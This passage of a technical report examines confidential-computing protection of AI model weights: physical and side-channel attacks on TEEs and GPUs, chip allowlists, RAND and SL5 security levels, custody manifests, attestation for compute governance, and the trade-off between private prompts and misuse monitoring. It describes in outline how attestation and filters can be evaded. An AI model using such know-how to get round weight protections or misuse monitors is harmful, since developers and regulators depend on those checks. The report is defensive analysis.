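The exclusion is reasonable in a developer's own data centre, where the developer chooses the guards and decides who may open a server. The TEE's main job there is to stop intruders who have broken in over the network, and TEE.fail doesn't help those intruders as long as the KMS serves only the developer's own machines. Insiders and the supply chain remain risks. A short visit with equipment that fits in a briefcase could be enough for an insider, and someone who handled a server before delivery could have copied its keys.

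In a large cloud, the exclusion is harder to accept, because the service provider has physical access to every server. The model owner therefore has to trust the provider's physical security and staff, though not the software its administrators run. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes substantial security at Google's data centres, with armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. It argues that an interposer attack there would involve several people, any of whom might reveal it.

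Goodin notes that it isn't clear whether a government could legally compel a cloud company to attack its own TEEs. The Ritual engineer's post points out that US national security letters forbid the recipient to tell the customer about the demand, and that the government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. But those letters demand records, so their number is weak evidence of how often anyone would order a physical attack.

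On a customer's premises, the exclusion removes the protection the model owner needs most. The customer owns the building, controls the operating system and can work on the server openly for months. For companies that already place weights there, such as Deepgram, CC mode still stops a customer who only has administrator access, but it can't be relied on against one willing to spend $1,000 and break the contract.

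### Which defences exist

Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with a microcode update, because the memory encryption is built into the hardware. The available defences are therefore to keep attackers away from the machines or to withhold keys from machines that attackers could reach.

Guarded sites exist today, and RAND's highest security levels also call for physical protection. Guards protect the weights only if the key management service verifies that each request comes from a guarded machine. Every major TEE includes a unique chip identifier in its attestation evidence, so a model owner can list the chips in its own data centres and release keys only to those chips. This works even if an attacker has stolen an Intel key from their own server, because Intel's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from, and that chip would not be on the list.

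Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, turns this into a certificate that an organisation signs for each of its chips. Checking one added about 5 milliseconds to an attestation in tests. Several other schemes serve the same purpose:

| Scheme | Hardware | Who vouches for the machine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | AMD | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Available to cloud providers |
| Intel POE | Intel | The machine's owner | Part of Intel's attestation software |
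| TEE Anchor | Intel, AMD and Arm | Any organisation | Open-source prototype |
| DCEA | Machines with a TPM, a separate security module | The cloud provider | Research proposal |
| Proof of Cloud | Various | An alliance that inspects machines | Early stage |

Cloud companies differ in the evidence they sign. Microsoft signs evidence that a confidential virtual machine runs in Azure. When the Ritual engineer wrote, Google had no equivalent signature for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines, although it was reportedly working on one. Amazon signs attestations for its Nitro system, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory. Rezabek (2026) argues that such provider-specific evidence is enough for a customer who has a contract with the provider. A model developer renting from a cloud company would have such a contract.

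A list of chips doesn't help on a customer's premises, where the attacker has physical access to the listed chip. It also protects only against attacks that require physical access. On AMD's older Milan processors, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrated a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. A model owner should therefore leave that generation off the list, even if the building is secure.

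The GPUs in the TEE.fail demonstration did not bind their reports to their virtual machines. Such a binding would stop attackers from using a report from another machine's GPU. An attacker with a real GPU and a stolen Intel key could still succeed, so the binding complements the list of chips. The planned Trusted I/O feature seems the natural place to add it.

Of these defences, only better memory encryption would protect hardware on the customer's premises. Active attacks like Battering RAM call for integrity protection, which detects altered data, and freshness protection, which detects old data that an attacker has put back. TEE.fail only reads memory traffic, so stopping it requires ciphertexts that change every time the processor writes to memory.

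Intel's early SGX for personal computers had this property. Intel dropped it when SGX moved to servers, where protected memory rose from 512 MB to 1 TB. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, 2025) describes strong cryptography as "abandoned by Intel, AMD, and Arm". TDX has an integrity check, but the check doesn't hide repeated values. Intel told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the cost of running servers, and Sakurai considers a hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026.

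De Meulemeester's other suggestion is to build memory into the processor's package, as NVIDIA does with the H100, though this limits the amount of memory. Programmers can also add a changing counter to each piece of data before the processor encrypts it. If the counter takes up half of each block, the data needs twice the memory, which might be acceptable for a few keys but hardly for a whole model.

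### Whether the GPU isolation attacks of late 2026 work in CC mode

Two attacks published in October and November 2026 need no physical access. In both, one customer of a shared server times its own memory accesses to spy on another. Neither paper reports an attack on CC mode, and the way CC mode works suggests that both attacks would fail against it.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, attacked the GH200, an NVIDIA module that combines a CPU with a Hopper GPU. Operators can divide its GPU into slices for different customers. The researchers found that the slices share counters that track memory use and the customers' containers share one driver. From one slice, they could identify the workload running in another with about 90% accuracy or more. They could also estimate how many tokens a small language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. NVIDIA replied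 that it didn't consider such a coarse leak a security issue.

Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* notes that CC mode on Hopper assigns only whole GPUs to a confidential virtual machine. Two customers would therefore not share a GPU or the driver that runs it, and PAGE404 depends on their sharing both.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to spy on one GPU from another in the same server. When a model keeps writing data to the CPU's memory, it slightly delays other GPUs that use the same memory controller. The researchers used these delays to estimate the length of a model's answers, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. The attack succeeded on about two thirds of fresh runs with the larger models. For some models, they could also infer whether the model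 had refused a request. They measured no leak from a standard production setup with vLLM.

Giving each customer a whole GPU would not stop this attack, but CC mode probably would. CC mode sends its transfers through an encrypted staging buffer, and the researchers found no signal when data passed through a staging buffer, though their test used an ordinary one. The attack would need to be tested again on systems with Trusted I/O, which removes the staging buffer. Both attacks reveal information about workloads and users' requests, but not the weights.

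## Attested hardware in weight security and compute governance

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), published more than a year before TEE.fail, made protection against physical attack a condition for using TEEs to guard the most sensitive models. The report drew on interviews with about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

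| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

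A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed.

### What RAND requires of a TEE

Confidential computing enters at SL4, with three conditions:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The TEE itself generates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key never leaves it.
- The TEE runs only audited, signed code, which outputs nothing except the model's response.

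RAND added the words "when available" because confidential computing on GPUs was not ready for production in mid-2024. It is now, but NVIDIA's GPUs still fail the condition on physical attacks. The condition on keys rules out the common arrangement in which an outside KMS releases the key. The auditable loader in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design meets much of the condition on code.

Besides the TEE, SL4 relies on hardware that caps how fast data can leave the protected site, for example at 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. A thief who compressed 16-bit weights to 4 bits would still need five years to send them out. But at roughly four bytes per token, the same cap allows only about 400 tokens per second from each site, which is very little for a public service. The experts disagreed sharply about whether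 such caps are practical.

At SL5, the weights must stay either on a completely isolated network or inside a new kind of hardware security module (HSM). Existing HSMs are tamper-resistant devices that use cryptographic keys without ever releasing them. RAND wants one that would hold model weights in the same way, support only inference and limited fine-tuning, and sit in a tamperproof enclosure. RAND specifies "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3 for the enclosure, although that standard has only four levels. RAND knew of no such device and judged SL5 unattainable at the time.

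### What developers have done about SL4 and SL5

In May 2024, OpenAI called for trusted computing on AI accelerators so that only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could decrypt a model's weights. NVIDIA's GPUs now support much of this. The labs' overall security was further behind in May 2025, when a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force estimated in a talk, *Security*, that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, since the labs do not publish their levels.

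Some developers have adopted parts of the scheme. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems holding its weights. In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended security in line with SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but said the whole field would have to adopt that level.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It published its first draft standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The TEE.fail attack required only a tiny fraction of those resources.

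The standard covers a lab's internal work because it focuses mainly on a model that can do AI research by itself. The lab's network has no outside connections. Machines that handle weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated parts of that network, not TEEs. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware limits the data that can leave it.

Thiergart and colleagues also require accelerators to protect the weights when the host machine is compromised. The accelerator must have its own hardware identity and key storage, control access to its own memory, encrypt its links to other accelerators and run only authorised code. It must also resist tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data.

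Blackwell meets some of these requirements, including encrypted links. But its memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE on the CPU, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks. Current accelerators also have no defence against "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines permitted operations to get data out. For example, one approved program might copy weights into a buffer, and another might send out the buffer's contents.

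Thiergart and colleagues see two ways to close this gap. One is the approach of Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, which removes the CPU from the set of trusted components and attests the sequence of tasks as well as each task. The other is for a lab to combine its operations into a few larger programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. The second approach would not need the chip maker's help, but it would complicate the lab's software. The physical protections require the chip maker's help, and new hardware features take years to develop.

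The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, with a note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents. The labs have therefore helped to write the standard without committing to it. The US government has also started work on standards. NIST (2026), the national standards institute, scheduled talks for its July 2026 workshop on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. It has also published drafts on confidential computing in the cloud and on AI data centre security, the latter summarised in the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

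### The Weight Custody Manifest

Under SL5, weights stay in guarded buildings, but some developers want to sell models that run on their customers' machines. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE, which Anthropic bought a month later, released an open standard for such deployments called the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest is a file that accompanies a model. It identifies the weights and states the conditions for decrypting them, including the approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply. The model's builder and a custodian both sign it.

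The custodian enforces the manifest by running a key service called a broker. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, the broker checks a fresh attestation against the manifest and then releases the weight key much as the KMS does in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design. The broker must already know which manifest to trust; otherwise, a customer could write and sign a more lenient one.

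The main addition to that design is that permission expires. The serving software must renew it at set intervals or stop and erase the key. The builder can therefore withdraw a model from a customer. However, erasure depends on the attested software and on a clock that the customer can't set back.

The public demonstration runs the broker and the machine as a single ordinary Python program, which uses a placeholder key and generates its own attestations. The broker released the key when Siddique supplied an approved measurement, but not when he changed the measurement. The standard's 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

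These tests show that the broker applies its rules correctly to the evidence it receives, but not whether a real chip's evidence is true. As Pogorelec notes, the broker can't distinguish an authorised key from an extracted one, so attacks like TEE.fail remain a threat. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on a real H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds. This is better evidence that the software works with real hardware, but these runs did not test resistance to a customer with physical access, whom the manifest is meant to restrain.

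### How a regulator could check a claim about a model

An ordinary attestation identifies the software on a machine. A regulator, or a rival state that has signed a treaty, would also want to know which model ran, what data went into it, how much computation the training used and where the chips are. Companies have begun to develop formats for such evidence. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, a specification for hardware-signed compliance records, which has the support of AMD, Intel and Microsoft.

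*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how to attest facts about large language models. For example, a developer might want to prove that it fine-tuned a model on a certain dataset without revealing the model or the dataset.

1. Someone requests the job and sends a challenge, which shows later that the evidence is fresh.
2. An attested program in an Intel TDX virtual machine reads the model, the settings and the data, and hashes each of them.
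3. The program runs the job, partly on an H100, and collects the GPU's own attestation.
4. It hashes the resulting model.
5. The processor signs a report that ties the challenge, the type of job and all the hashes to the program's measurement.
6. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the hashes with reference values from an authority it trusts.

The developer can link several such reports. One might show that a model came from a certain fine-tuning job, and another that the same model produced a certain answer.

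Large datasets complicate the second step. They often stay on disk, where a hostile host could change a record after the program has hashed it. The program therefore has to hash each record as it reads it. But training reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash instead:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

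The function *h* maps each record *b* to an element of a large finite field, and *M_b* is the number of times *b* appears in the collection *M*. Multiplication is commutative, so the records can be read in any order. To stop the host from secretly swapping records, the program adds each record's position in the dataset to the record before hashing it.

The overhead was below 11% for common operations. This excludes the overhead of confidential computing itself, because the baseline already ran in a TDX virtual machine. Hashing records from disk added much more overhead. Computing statistics on BookCorpus, a collection of books, took 332 minutes without hashing and 577 minutes with it, an increase of 74%. The paper reports 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the longer total. When the whole dataset was in memory, the program hashed it once, and the increase was 0.02%.

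The statistics job does little computation per record, so hashing takes up a large share of its time. Training does far more computation per record, so hashing should add relatively little to its total time. However, the only model the researchers trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and the largest they fine-tuned had 8 billion. Frontier training would also need attestations from thousands of GPUs at once.

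A verifier could estimate the computation used in training from attested facts, although the method does not count it directly. Training an ordinary language model takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The developer would have to disclose *N* and *D*, or the attested program could calculate the total and reveal only that.

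Attestation evidence covers only the jobs a developer chooses to report. It can show that a reported training run stayed under a limit, but not that the developer had no other runs. An owner can also turn CC mode off and use the GPU without producing attestation. A regulator who wants to rule out secret training therefore needs to account for all the chips.

### What compute governance would add to the chips

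Yonadav Shavit proposed one such system in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced each snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. NVIDIA's GPUs already have some of the necessary parts, since they run only signed firmware and hold unique keys. The logging firmware would be new, and protecting it from an owner with physical access would probably require new hardware.

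*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes adding a separate processor to each accelerator to monitor its work and enforce rules such as a limit on training computation. A tamper-protected enclosure would surround both. The processor's design would be open to inspection, and the parties to an agreement could update its rules. Today's GPUs can sign a description of their configuration, but they have no independent processor that can block the owner's work, so this plan depends on new hardware.

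#### Checking where a chip is

Location is the claim closest to practical use, because the United States wants to stop restricted chips from being smuggled. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on exported advanced chips within 180 days of enactment. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring the same idea. In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built optional software that uses the GPU's confidential computing features and estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers.

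The method relies on the speed of light, *c*. If a server sends a challenge and receives the chip's reply after *t* seconds, the distance *d* between them satisfies

d ≤ ct / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 km away. The owner can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away.

A full attestation is too slow for locating hardware by timing its reply. In tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, producing the CPU and GPU evidence took 0.8 to 1.1 seconds. Light travels more than 200,000 km in that time, so the reply could have come from anywhere on Earth. A working system would have to use the attestation to set up a key beforehand, then time a much faster reply made with that key.

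The GPU itself also has to send the reply. If software on the CPU replies, a smuggler could place an ordinary server in an approved country and forward reports from a GPU elsewhere, much like the borrowed GPU reports in TEE.fail. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could also put the key in another machine at the approved site. Today's chips can therefore support a location check that catches careless diversion, but a determined smuggler with physical access could probably defeat it.

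### Whether hidden prompts would prevent misuse monitoring

Confidential inference can hide users' prompts from the company that provides the model. This conflicts with another part of RAND's scheme, under which developers should monitor queries both automatically and manually from SL3 upwards and block malicious ones. Developers cannot review queries manually if nobody at the company can read them.

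The strongest argument for keeping prompts readable is that it helps catch new kinds of misuse. Automated filters look for patterns their designers anticipated, while investigators who can read conversations may notice an unfamiliar attack, connect accounts that each ask for a harmless-looking part of it, and find out afterwards what an attacker learned. Monitoring also protects the weights indirectly, by helping to detect people who collect large numbers of a model's answers to train an imitation. Detecting this requires linking requests over time, which is difficult in a system that hides users' identities and erases each request.

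Defenders of confidential inference reply that the filter can run inside the TEE, where it can process the unencrypted prompt and answer and block a request without showing it to anyone. Meta already checks outputs this way in its private AI service for WhatsApp. If the rules for reporting a conversation are part of the measured software, the company can't widen them without changing a measurement that users can check, which ordinary monitoring doesn't offer. Providers also hold less readable data for a thief to steal or a court to demand.

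OpenAI has described a compromise for its planned private service: automated systems would detect problems and pass only serious cases to a small team of reviewers. Users would then have to judge whether the definition of a serious case is narrow enough. Publishing the filter would help them, but it would also help attackers find inputs that get past it. If the company keeps the filter secret, an outside auditor could inspect it, and the attestation could include its hash.

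Filters inside the TEE seem a reasonable substitute for reading prompts to block known misuse, but a weaker one for investigation. Developers of dangerous models can avoid this loss when they run their own service, by protecting only the weights, as the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design allows, and still reading the prompts. The conflict between monitoring and privacy is harder to avoid on a customer's premises, because customers often choose local hardware to keep their data private.

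### Whether a rival state would trust the chip maker

Every attestation depends on a signature that traces back to a manufacturer. In the system of Chantasantitam and colleagues, a verifier also gets the firmware reference values from Intel and NVIDIA. The manufacturers could in principle certify a false key or approve firmware with a hidden function.

A rival state has good reasons to refuse this. Both companies are American and subject to American law, and much of their firmware is closed. A Chinese inspector would have to trust them to report honestly on American laboratories. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for location tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Switching to Huawei's chips would reverse the problem, because the United States would then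 have to trust a Chinese manufacturer.

The best reply is that a state using foreign chips already depends on their maker. A company able to hide a function in its attestation system could also hide one elsewhere in the chip. Many countries accept this dependence. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that most products sold as "sovereign" AI still rely on foreign technology. A manufacturer would also risk losing its foreign customers if it were caught issuing a false attestation report. It is reasonable for a domestic regulator, or a model owner that rents American servers, to trust the chip maker in exchange for the evidence that attestation provides.

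This reply is weaker for a treaty, because a buyer that accepts the risk of a backdoor in its own machines has not agreed to rely on their manufacturer to vouch for an adversary's machines. The adversary also owns the machines under inspection, so it could extract a signing key and forge reports without the manufacturer's help.

Two states could reduce their dependence on one company by requiring evidence from devices that each of them supplied. The SL5 standard similarly requires data on its network links to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. The open design proposed by Petrie and colleagues would also help, but each side would still need to take random chips apart to check that the factory had followed the design. Until such hardware exists, attestation could support treaty inspections but not replace them.
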